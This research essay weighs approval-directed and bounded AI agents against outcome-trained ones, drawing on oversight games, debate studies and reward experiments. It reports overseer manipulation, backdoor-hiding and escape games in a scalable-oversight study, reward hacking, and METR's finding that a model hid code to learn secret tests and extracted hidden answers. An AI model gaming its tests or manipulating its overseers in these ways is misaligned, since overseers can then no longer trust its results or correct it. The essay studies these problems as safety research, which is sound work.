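So far the overseer has judged finished proposals. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) describes a version in which she judges earlier, while the agent is still considering what to do. Demski starts with *wireheading*, in which an agent tampers with the source of its reward instead of doing its job. An agent that tries to maximize a future score has a reason to rewrite the program that produces the score. Designers can remove this reason by having the agent evaluate each plan with its current scoring program. A plan to rewrite the program then scores poorly, because it achieves nothing by the current standard.

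Demski calls this the easy problem. The hard problem arises when the score depends on what a human likes, because the agent can then manipulate the human. He sees approval-directed agents as another use of the same trick. The agent judges a plan by what the overseer thinks of it now, so a plan to brainwash her fails because she would object to it, even if she might be delighted afterward.

Under this scheme, the agent would have to rely on a learned model of the overseer's judgment, and Demski asked how anyone could trust that model. He also asked how such an agent could compete with systems that plan, "given the obvious advantages of planning ahead".

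Byrnes returned to both worries in March 2026 in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. He points out that even one person going about their day considers several plans a second, or millions a year. Useful AI labor might require billions or trillions of evaluations. No human could make that many, so a learned imitation of the overseer has to make them inside the agent.

The imitated overseer's ignorance limits the agent's thinking. Byrnes imagines an AI inventing advanced nanotechnology that considers whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up to sound like a future concept. The imitated overseer doesn't know what the phrase means, so she can't say whether the idea is worth another minute's thought. This limit is tighter than the one in his 2023 argument, where the AI could pursue strange ideas for five hours as long as it ended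 with a step that an auditor would like. If the overseer judges every thought, the AI may drop a strange idea before it leads to anything she could recognize as good.

### Pride as evidence

Byrnes doubts that amplification can raise this limit enough, but he thinks approval-directed agents may be worth saving without it. His evidence is human pride. In his example, Alex takes pride in being honest because he admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise, but he dislikes the idea of tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest as soon as it occurs to him, because he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The imagined Hugh does the job that Demski's scheme gives to the overseer, and he makes Alex less likely to deceive the real Hugh.

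Byrnes attributes the feeling to "Approval Reward", an innate reward that he hypothesizes exists in the human brain. Whatever the mechanism, people can be highly intelligent and still care about imagined approval, so he concludes that the two are compatible. He doesn't claim to have a plan for building an AI this way, and says he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to one.

A commenter under the post wondered whether humans lose performance in the same way. John von Neumann and Terence Tao chose mathematics, where other people can check an answer much more easily than find it. They could have worked on philosophy or long-term strategy, where results are hard to judge. If the need for approval steers the ablest people away from work that others can't judge, then humans aren't evidence that the problem can be solved. Byrnes thought enjoyment explained part of the choice, and gave the example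 of one of his children, who at about eight would interrupt dinner-table talk about politics to share a discovery about perfect squares.

He also said his point was narrower than the commenter supposed. A string theorist might try to act in ways that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, although neither has ever evaluated a paper on string theory. This makes the analogy more plausible, but it also means that pride shows much less about performance. Wanting the imagined figure's approval can stop the theorist from faking a result, but it can't help her choose which equation to try next. For that she relies on her own curiosity and her wish to see the theory work. Human pride is therefore good evidence that approval can restrain a capable agent that has other goals, but weak evidence that approval alone can direct one.

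Developers could use approval as a veto in the same way. An overseer who only rejects bad steps doesn't have to find the bolt email among a million similar ones. But as with LawZero's guardrail, another system still has to choose the steps.

The commenter also objected that nothing corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is actually good, and that people who behave well may do so partly because their intelligence is limited, a protection that developers of more capable AI would remove. Byrnes replied that some people act on their self-image even when they are sure nobody will find out, or when they expect the people they love to despise them for it. He thinks that if a brain can sometimes do this, it is worth learning how. That is a reasonable basis for research, but it doesn't reduce what is lost today by requiring approval.

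To get around the nanotechnology problem, someone else proposed that developers reward the AI for explaining a concept like plasma flux resonances well enough that the imitated overseer could rerun the experiments behind it. The AI didn't start with this concept, so if the concept is any good, the AI must have built it from others that are closer to what the overseer knows. If the AI can't explain it that well, the concept may be nonsense, and the overseer should reject it. This could work when only a few new concepts separate the AI from the overseer, but with a long chain of them, she would need an education before she could approve the next step.

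### Letting the agent explain itself

Three of MONA's developers, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, say in a blog post that giving up good but incomprehensible plans is probably a worthwhile trade for strongly superhuman systems. They add that the agent can still surprise its overseer. It could carry out a familiar strategy at a speed and scale no human could manage, or devise a new strategy and explain why it would work. The overseer could also commission thousands of hours of research into what a step might lead to.

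It would be reasonable to spend thousands of hours approving the design of a factory, but not an email about bolts. The developers would also have to keep the AI's explanations honest. Byrnes expects an AI trained on audits to begin by giving helpful reasons for its proposals. Over time, he thinks, the reasons would become more elaborate and then manipulative, and would include outright falsehoods wherever the auditors couldn't check. He accepts that this is much less dangerous than an AI that manipulates people into helping it escape. But a misleading explanation hurts performance more than no explanation does, because it makes the overseer's ratings less accurate.

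Under the blog post, a commenter worried that an agent trained only on judgments would learn to impress its judges without accomplishing anything. Shah replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table on a computer. The overseer might carelessly approve a click on "Menu" when the agent should have clicked "Book". But she can see what the agent has done so far, so she should next approve going back, and she is unlikely to repeat the mistake right away. Shah expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. He would also show the overseer the screen that appears after each click, because he thought this was safe and a good way to avoid silly errors. He took no position on how the agent would compare with one trained on outcomes.

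His example is convincing for tasks in which mistakes show up quickly and do little harm. Most computer work is like this, and so are many small steps of the lidar project. But in the airplane example, an overseer who passes over the bolt email may not learn of her mistake until a bolt fails a year later.

### Tests of overseers weaker than the AI

Several groups have measured how well a weaker overseer can judge a stronger system. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) set up four games between a "Guard", the overseer, and a "Houdini", a model trying to get past it. In one, Houdini hid a backdoor in a program and Guard tried to detect it. In another, a judge decided which of two debaters was right. The other two were Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor, and a simulation of an AI trying to escape from a company.

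The researchers measured each model's general ability on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A gap of 400 points means that the stronger side should win 10 times out of 11. They then calculated how well oversight would work across a gap of that size if developers could build a chain of overseers, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one. Every link has to hold, so the chance of success is

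$$p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_n$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that Guard wins at link $i$. With the best number of links, success rates were 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for hidden backdoors and 9.4 percent for the escape simulation. Debate did best at 51.7 percent, but a judge who flips a coin gets 50 percent. The rates fell further when the system under oversight was stronger.

These results are discouraging for anyone hoping that a chain of modestly better overseers will keep up by itself. But they come from games in which the researchers told the stronger model to defeat its overseer. An approval-directed agent has an incentive to fool its overseer about the current step, but it should have much less reason to plan a campaign against her. The details were also less discouraging than the totals. Stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, but they were no better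 at hiding a working one. In the debate game, stronger models did better as judges but not as debaters. Engels and colleagues note that their backdoors were often obvious to humans, and that role-playing an escape differs greatly from attempting one.

Debate addresses the weakness of one-sided explanation, because a second AI has a reason to point out what the first left out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both arrangements on 507 people. Participants chose which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true. Some first read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement. Others questioned a single copy that argued for its assigned statement. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about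 the topic.

Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate. Among those who questioned a single adviser, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which could easily be chance. The improvement from debate is encouraging, but 57.6 percent is not far above a coin flip. In the illustration above, an overseer who picks the better of two steps 60 percent of the time gets less than a third of the possible gain from a thousand proposals. The comparison is loose because the participants were choosing between a true and a false claim rather than the better of two steps. They were also members of the public who read a few hundred words, and a chief engineer judging lidar would know far more about the subject.

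Groups did better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Confidence also predicted accuracy for individuals. Judgments with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, but made up only 28 percent of the total. An overseer who judged steps only when she was that sure would be more reliable, but would leave nearly three-quarters of the project's steps undecided.

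Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered the small model Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop was not statistically significant. These mixed results are a problem for the plan to give overseers AI help, because a project with millions of steps would need AI judges for most of them.

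Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They had a strong model solve a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker model judge whether the answer was correct. The judge read either the solver's defense of its own answer alone, or that defense plus comments from a critic that could agree or disagree. The judge's score averaged how well it identified correct answers and how well it identified wrong ones.

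Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two. In the pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without testing them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could check for both conditions before relying on a critic.

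The experiment also supports the common claim that judging is easier than producing. In one successful pair, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 percent of the puzzles by itself, while the model it judged solved 62.5 percent. A critic still improved Gemini's verdicts by 14 points. Most of the improvement across the successful pairs came from the judge rejecting wrong answers it would otherwise have endorsed. This is valuable in training, because endorsing a wrong answer rewards the mistake. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so the help need not take much computation.

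Debate isn't the best format for every judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with *disagreement resolution*, in which two AI advisers work through their differences step by step and try to reach a consensus. Disagreement resolution did 6.3 percent better than debate for the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse for two stronger judges. The weakest judges may find an agreed answer easier to follow than an argument, but they would also be the least able to notice if both advisers agreed on something false.

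In training, the AI has many chances to learn the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports less reward hacking with debate than with ordinary training on AI feedback. In debate, one model gives a solution, another criticizes it, and the first replies before the judge decides. In their survey of the field, Carro and colleagues describe an experiment in which training against a weaker judge made debaters more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge.

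The same survey helps to separate two of Byrnes's complaints. In earlier studies, debate helped most when the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see, because they could quote the parts that mattered. An overseer who hasn't followed the airplane project is in much the same position, so a critic that has read all the project's records could tell her why the bolt email matters. Debate didn't consistently help judges who could already see everything relevant. Their position is closer to that of the experts looking at Move 37, who could see the whole board but still couldn't see why the move was good.

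No overseer in these experiments had to choose the next step in a months-long project. Researchers could test how well overseers do this with records of finished engineering projects. They would cut off each record at a random point, mix the step that later proved valuable with a thousand plausible alternatives, and see how highly overseers ranked that step with and without AI help. If Byrnes is right, overseers would rank it poorly unless they studied the records for nearly as long as the engineers had worked on the projects.

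## Whether long-horizon skill has to be trained with outcome rewards

An overseer who can't tell which step in a sensor project is best can still see, six months later, whether the sensor works. Developers who want an AI that finishes long projects may therefore stop rating its steps and reward it for the result. That would defeat much of the purpose of an approval-directed agent, because a reward for the result reinforces whatever led to it, including steps that nobody understood.

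The argument that developers will end up doing this runs as follows:

1. Long projects need planning, so a good agent has to choose some steps for what they make possible later.
2. An overseer's ratings leave out part of what makes a plan work.
3. The final result leaves nothing out, because it depends on every step, whether or not anyone saw the point of it.
4. Developers who want the most capable agent will therefore reward results.

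Long projects need planning almost by definition, but the other claims are empirical. How much the ratings leave out depends on the overseer. The result leaves nothing out only if developers measure the right thing and can wait long enough to see it. Whether they will reward results depends on how much better that makes the agents.

The argument also assumes that an AI has to learn planning from its rewards. Language models first learn from text written by people who plan, so they may need rewards mainly to bring out an ability to plan that they already have. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model trained only to predict the next piece of text can still write coherent paragraphs, even though that training never rewards it for the paragraph as a whole.

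### A thousand ratings or one result

The commenter under Soares's post who imagined training an AI on hourly ratings was answering this kind of argument. In his example, a person reviews each hour of the AI's work on a six-month project and rates how good its actions seem for the long-term goal. He expected the highly rated actions to differ considerably from the best ones for reaching the goal, but in ways that make danger less likely. He thought the AI would probably come to want to take actions that a rater expects to work out well, or something close to that, instead of wanting the long-term result. He considered it unclear whether such an AI would perform much worse. He added that rewarding long-run results is very expensive, even if the "long run" is only two hours.

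In the same discussion, Christiano thought that a system that earns high reward in many different situations is especially likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it, largely regardless of how long its tasks are. On his view, even an AI trained on hourly ratings might want high ratings badly enough to cause trouble.

Six months contain about 1,000 working hours, so each project would give the developers either 1,000 hourly ratings or one final result. As a rough model, suppose each hour's work adds an independent amount to the final result, with a standard deviation of 1, and the developers want to know whether running a freezing test in hour 40 helps. If they see only the final result, the other 999 hours add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{999}\approx 32$, and they would have to average about 1,000 projects to reduce it to 1. If an overseer rates each hour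 directly, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 3, averaging nine projects is enough, because $3/\sqrt{9}=1$.

But averaging won't remove a consistent bias, such as the overseer's preference for tidy reports, whereas the finished sensor's range doesn't depend on the overseer's opinion. The argument for outcome rewards is therefore strongest where developers can run thousands of projects cheaply and measure what they care about, as they can for many programming tasks but not for lidar sensors.

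Rewarding only results also makes it hard to learn from tasks that the AI nearly always fails. A common algorithm called GRPO has a model attempt the same task several times, then compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and each success earns 1, the successful attempts score about 1.7 and the failures about −0.6. As *My FAULT* (2026) explains, every step in an attempt gets the attempt's score, so the model also learns to repeat steps that wasted time in a successful attempt. If all 16 attempts fail, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing from them. For a task that the model completes once in 1,000 attempts, all 16 would fail in about 98 percent of groups.

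### Early results from mathematics

Researchers first compared the two kinds of feedback on math problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that, on grade-school problems, feedback on final answers produced about as many correct answers as feedback on each step and needed less labeling. But to get correct reasoning as well, they needed step feedback or a learned model that imitated it.

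Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), found a clear advantage for step feedback on harder, competition-style problems. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-horizon agents, points out that this took 800,000 human labels. At a minute per label, that would be more than 13,000 hours. Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a grader that picked the best of many finished solutions. They did not train the solver on the grader's scores, so their result shows that step labels can improve a grader but leaves open whether they improve an agent.

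DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length mainly with outcome rewards, and decided against using reward models that score each reasoning step. According to its 2025 paper, steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and people could not label enough steps by hand. The developers also expected the model to learn to exploit any learned scorer, which they would then have to keep retraining. They still thought such a scorer could be useful for ranking finished answers.

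DeepSeek's decision is good evidence that developers will choose outcome rewards when answers are easy to check, as they are in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about projects whose results take months to arrive, because although labeling is still expensive, outcome rewards would require a long wait.

### What outcome rewards teach an agent

Unlike mathematics solvers, agents act, see what happens and act again. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined what such agents learn from outcome rewards. Its main experiments used two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and four kinds of task. In a grid game called FrozenLake, the agent had to find its way to a goal. In a programming task, it submitted a program, saw which tests failed, and tried again up to ten times. The other two tasks involved software tools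 and databases.

The trained agents completed more tasks when they had plenty of turns, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when they had few. These are the percentages of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of eight attempts:

| | FrozenLake, a quarter of the turns | FrozenLake, all turns | Programming, a quarter of the turns | Programming, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.3 | 61.6 | 34.0 | 48.3 |
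| Outcome rewards | 28.7 | 72.4 | 29.2 | 59.0 |
| Outcome rewards, varied turn limits | 37.6 | 73.5 | 38.1 | 61.2 |

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues compared the next actions of the original and trained models in identical situations. They could score these actions precisely in FrozenLake, where a program can calculate the value of every move, and in programming, by counting the tests passed. The trained model's action was better in only 42.8 percent of FrozenLake situations and 46.8 percent of programming situations. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

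The trained model recovered from errors better than the original model. When the researchers deliberately introduced an error, the trained model chose the better next action in about two-thirds of cases. Starting from the same errors, it completed 51.3 percent of FrozenLake games, compared with 38.6 percent for the original model. In programming, the figures were 38.5 and 22.9 percent.

This fits Soares's account of long tasks quite well. The outcome rewards taught the agents to get past obstacles, which he considers the essence of wanting something. It also suggests that an overseer who only rates steps in projects that are going smoothly will leave out something important. *The Horizon Gap* describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, and the models rarely recovered.

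An overseer can reward recovery too, though. The lidar developers could put the agent into projects in which a supplier has already closed or a prototype has cracked, and ask the chief engineer to rate what it does next. It is an open question whether this would teach recovery as well as outcome rewards do. The engineer's ratings would have some advantage when mistakes are permanent. An agent that has learned to rely on second chances may do well at programming, where a failed test does almost no harm, but a lidar company can't take back a \$200,000 order for the wrong lasers.

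The details give mild reason to think people could follow an outcome-trained agent's steps. On a set of command-line tasks, the original model might plausibly have taken most of the trained model's individual actions, but the trained model was far more likely to produce whole successful sequences. Small preferences can compound in this way. If training makes the right action 10 percent more likely at each of 50 steps, the whole sequence becomes $1.1^{50}\approx 117$ times as likely. So at least in these small models, outcome rewards seem to have helped the model combine ordinary steps more reliably, without producing many surprising moves like AlphaGo's Move 37.

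Zhu and colleagues also reduced agents' weakness under short turn limits without rating any steps. They varied the limit during training and told the agent what it was, so it sometimes had to succeed with few retries. When agents had a quarter of the usual turns, this raised success by an average of 7.5 percentage points across tasks, models and algorithms. Developers may therefore be able to fix some faults of outcome training by changing the tasks, which would make them less likely to use an overseer's ratings.

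### Step scores that depend on the result

Many recent papers on agents report that step rewards help. For bounded designs, the source of those rewards matters. A rating based on foresight uses only the proposed step and what came before it. Other methods use what happened next or how the whole attempt ended.

Suppose developers score a step by letting the agent finish the project eight times from that point. If six attempts succeed, the step gets 0.75. This score is an outcome reward, even though it is assigned to a single step. It would favor the earlier test rig that exaggerated the range of cheap lasers, and MONA's rules forbid this kind of scoring.

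*HISR* (2026) divides step rewards for agents into those that need labels for the steps, which are expensive and often noisy, and those that work backward from the final outcome. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) falls between the two. A judge rates an action after seeing the situation right after it, and in this respect is like the overseer in Shah's restaurant example. The developers add the average of several such ratings to the outcome reward and report that this helps on long tasks. Because the outcome is still part of the reward, the method gives no evidence about what an agent could learn from ratings alone.

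| Basis of the step score | What the scorer can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | The proposed step and what came before | Farquhar and colleagues' main MONA experiments |
| Immediate effect | The step and the situation right after it | The judge in *OpenClaw-RL* |
| Final result | How the attempt ended | One of the two families in *HISR* |

Zhu and colleagues tested something close to a true foresight rating. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model far more capable than the agents, was given the history of an attempt and the number of turns left, and rated each proposed action from 0 to 10 before the agent carried it out. Its ratings were not consistently good enough across tasks, especially on the more realistic tool-use task. In FrozenLake, the researchers could instead calculate each move's exact value and use it as the reward, and the agent then did much better when it had few turns.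 This suggests that the difficulty lies in getting good ratings rather than in rewarding individual steps. The experiment did not test MONA, which would also have to stop later rewards from affecting earlier steps.

Good ratings of agents' work take a lot of time. If the chief engineer needs ten minutes to rate an hour of work, 1,000 ratings take her about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work for each project. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls human labels for each step an agent takes prohibitively expensive, and says that models trained to replace the human raters often fail on new tasks. Developers have mostly avoided collecting such ratings. According to *AgentProcessBench* (2026), they usually improve language-model agents by training them on successful examples or rewarding them for outcomes.

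It can also be hard to say which step was wrong. A grader can find a false line in a mathematical proof, but an agent may fail because it never checked a supplier's stock or spent too long on a hopeless idea. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that judge other models' work. Rewarding them only for their final verdict also made them better at finding the first wrong step. On agent tasks, two models that reason at length before answering improved by 5.4 and 4.5 percentage points, and a model that doesn't improved by 2.5. The gains were smaller than in mathematics because failures on agent tasks often had no clearly wrong step.

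This suggests that an AI judge, like the chief engineer, could learn from the results of old projects and then rate steps in new projects without seeing how those projects turn out. The agent could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so the lidar company would need to check the ratings regularly.

### From short tasks to longer ones

Developers could avoid much of the disadvantage of forgoing outcome rewards if an AI trained on short tasks could also do long ones. The evidence so far is mixed. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes a small model that learned to complete four-step workflows perfectly but then completed only 5 of 20 eight-step workflows and none of 20 sixteen-step workflows.

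However, after training on examples of sixteen-step workflows, the same small model completed 17 of 20, and larger models completed all 20. The training method was *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce correct examples, so the models learned the longer tasks without any outcome reward. This is a counterexample to the claim that long-horizon skill requires outcome rewards. But someone who already knows how to do the workflow must produce the examples, and nobody can supply a correct example of designing a radically cheaper sensor.

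Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, linked simple arithmetic problems into chains. In one chain, a babysitter's pay multiplied by ten becomes the price of a wallet in the next problem, and the money still needed for the wallet becomes the length of a letter in the one after that. The model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, solved 82.79 percent of single problems. If errors were independent, it should have solved

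$$0.8279^2\approx 68.5\%$$

of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1 percent. Long chains evidently need something extra, such as keeping track of earlier results.

Outcome rewards for single problems raised the score on two-problem chains only to 39.4 percent. Training on five-problem chains from the start didn't help on long chains, because the model succeeded too rarely to learn much. The model did better when training began with single problems and moved to longer chains in stages, still rewarding only the final answer. It ended up solving 58.5 percent of two-problem chains and 9.8 percent of five-problem chains, up from 3.6 percent. Each stage also prepared the model for the next, as when training on chains of up to three problems raised its score on four-problem chains from 6.7 to 15.6 percent.

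Motwani and colleagues argue that gradually increasing task length provides about as much information as rewarding every step. This weakens the apparent advantage of having many hourly ratings, at least for tasks that developers can generate and check automatically. The lidar developers, however, have no stock of one-day, one-week and one-month sensor projects with known answers.

In text adventure games, too, skill learned on shorter tasks partly carries over to longer ones. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on quests with a four-step solution. Its success on eight-step quests in a larger world rose from 1 to 12 percent, but training on the eight-step quests raised it to 59 percent. Giving rewards at more of the turns made agents learn faster, though the benefit depended heavily on the training algorithm.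 On real programming tasks, outcome training achieved nothing when the agent could make only 10 tool calls. With 40 calls and more room for its responses, success rose from 4 to 22 percent.

*Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports that giving agents more turns during training improved performance on complicated tasks involving several apps, but hurt performance on a tool-use benchmark and made training unstable.

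Models that do well on short tasks also tend to do well on long ones. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues found that scores on a simple test of adaptability had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. But a model that is good at both may have had better training of every kind, so the correlation doesn't show that training a model on the short test would improve its software work.

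These results are a problem for anyone who hopes to train an agent on separate one-hour jobs and then give it a six-month project. They are less of a problem for the hourly-rating proposal, because the overseer would rate hours within a real six-month project. In hour 700, the agent would have to use what it found in hour 40, and the rating could reflect whether it did. The experiments suggest that agents need practice on long tasks, but they don't show that a reward has to reinforce actions from throughout the task.

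### How far agents have come, and how much they cheat

The best-known measure of what agents can do on long tasks is METR's *50 percent time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR estimates it from more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. It later estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for a stronger model, which shows how quickly agents have improved.

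A 1,000-hour project is still about 60 times longer than 16 hours, and a company would want better than even odds of success. The tasks also all involve software, so the measurements are weak evidence about work with prototypes and suppliers. *The Horizon Gap* adds that three of the most widely used agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, were published without figures for how long people take, which makes it hard to check METR's trend on other benchmarks.

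In June 2026, METR (2026) could not settle on a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated horizon depended enormously on how it scored those attempts:

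| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. Its upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

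The results show that someone who looked only at whether the final tests passed could greatly overestimate how much useful work an agent can do, since the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. If a developer used the same test results as rewards and didn't notice the exploits, training would reinforce them. The results don't show how OpenAI trained Sol.

Outcome scores can mislead even when no model cheats. *The Horizon Gap* describes a manual check of solutions to SWE-bench problems. In about a third of the apparent successes, the issue report or its comments had revealed the fix. In almost another third, the tests were too weak to show whether the fix was correct. Without these cases, one leading system's score fell from 12.47 to 3.97 percent.

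The claim that results leave nothing out is therefore wrong for the results that developers can usually measure. During a long task, a capable agent has many chances to find something the test doesn't check. Developers can respond as METR did, by inspecting what the agent did and treating a dishonest success as a failure, but then somebody has to judge the steps. Outcomes are hard to measure, so even developers who choose them because steps are hard to rate have a reason to use overseers, at least as a check.

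### An experiment that could decide the matter

The published comparisons mostly use small models and short tasks, and they often mix step ratings with outcome rewards. A better test would train four copies of one capable model on the same long projects. One copy would get a reward only for the finished project. Another would get only foresight ratings, with no credit from later rewards, and its raters would never see how the steps they rated turned out. A third would get step scores calculated from the final result, and a fourth would learn only from examples of good work. Each copy would have the same total training budget, including the cost of people's time.

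Two-day software projects would be long enough for a first experiment. If raters judge each half hour of a 16-hour project, they give 32 ratings, so 1,000 projects need 32,000. At five minutes each, that is about 2,700 hours of work, which a large AI company could afford. The researchers should introduce failures partway through some projects to see which agents recover, and should use raters of different ability, including some who know less than the model.

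The final comparison would need detailed tests and expert reviews that played no part in any of the training, so that an agent could not win by having learned to fool its own reward. If $S_O(h)$ is the outcome-trained agent's score on projects of length $h$, and $S_F(h)$ is the score of the agent trained on foresight ratings, the important quantity is

$$G(h)=S_O(h)-S_F(h)$$

The researchers would measure $G(h)$ for projects of two hours, two days and two weeks. If long-horizon skill needs outcome rewards, $G(h)$ should be positive and grow with project length, even with the best raters. If better raters close most of the gap, the problem is the quality of oversight, and developers could spend money on improving it instead. $G(h)$ could also be negative while the outcome-trained agent earns more of its own reward, as happened in MONA's coding experiment. In that case, outcome training would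 have made the agent better at passing tests than at doing the work.

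## Whether developers would accept the cost

Even if experiments showed that bounded designs do less, some developers might choose them. A lidar company may expect an unrestricted agent to deliver a cheaper sensor, but also fear that it will break into a supplier's computers in the process. Its choice depends on how much less work a bounded design would do, what an accident would cost, and who would pay for the damage.

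### What a whole economy might give up

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organization RAND, cites Gwern's claim that agents have an economic advantage and tries to measure it. He compares two imaginary futures. In "Tool World", AI assists people but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI agents can do any worker's job, and companies can run as many as their computing hardware supports. Economic output in the two worlds is

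$$Y_{\text{Tool}}=K^{\alpha}\,(A L_H)^{1-\alpha}\qquad Y_{\text{Agent}}=K^{\alpha}\,[A(L_H+\omega L_{AI})]^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $K$ is capital such as machines and buildings, $A$ is the level of technology, $L_H$ is the number of human workers, and $L_{AI}$ is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of $\omega$ people, where $\omega$ is between 1 and 10, and $\alpha$ is 0.35. Research raises $A$ in both worlds. An AI tool makes a human researcher 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive, while an AI agent does the work of 1 to 20 researchers by itself.

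Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, each with different guesses about the unknown quantities.

| | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, the Agent World economy ends up 3.55 times as large as the Tool World one. A few simulations with explosive growth pull this average up. Twenty years at the median rates would give a ratio of only

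$$\left(\frac{1.046}{1.020}\right)^{20}\approx 1.65$$

Tool World grew faster in about 2 percent of the simulations. Other forecasts of AI's effect vary even more widely. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) reports that published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth range from 0.1 to 30 percent.

Much of the gap between Tool World and Agent World follows from how they are defined. As Sytsma says, Tool World can't grow much faster than its human population allows, and Agent World doesn't have that limit. In his model, tools also help only with research, so an AI that lets an accountant finish in half the time adds nothing directly to output. The model therefore probably understates the value of tools.

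Tool World is also more restrictive than the bounded designs. A company could run thousands of copies of an approval-directed agent without an engineer supervising each one, and those copies would count partly as Agent World workers. The gap between the two worlds is therefore better read as an upper limit on what developers would give up by using bounded designs than as an estimate.

The simulations leave out most reasons for caution. Sytsma assumes that people have solved alignment and that the change to an economy of agents causes no disruption. He also does not model economies that use both tools and agents, or rivalry between countries.

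He then estimates that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for its slower growth through 2045. The lower figure is for a planner who strongly dislikes risk, and for the United States it is about \$32 trillion. Sytsma considers this a fairly low threshold if the danger is human extinction. If Agent World's growth advantage continued after 2045, the threshold would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

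His results also suggest that keeping people in charge of research would sacrifice little growth at first but a great deal later. Growth improves only slightly when agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but enormously when they make up more than 90 percent. If that is right, a developer's willingness to keep people in charge today is a poor guide to whether it will be willing in 2040.

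### A break-even calculation

A company doesn't choose a growth rate for the world. It compares two systems for a job. Let the unrestricted agent's work be worth 1, and let $L$ be the expected losses from incidents it causes, on the same scale. A bounded agent's work is worth $c$, after subtracting any incidents of its own. The bounded agent is the better choice when

$$c>1-L$$

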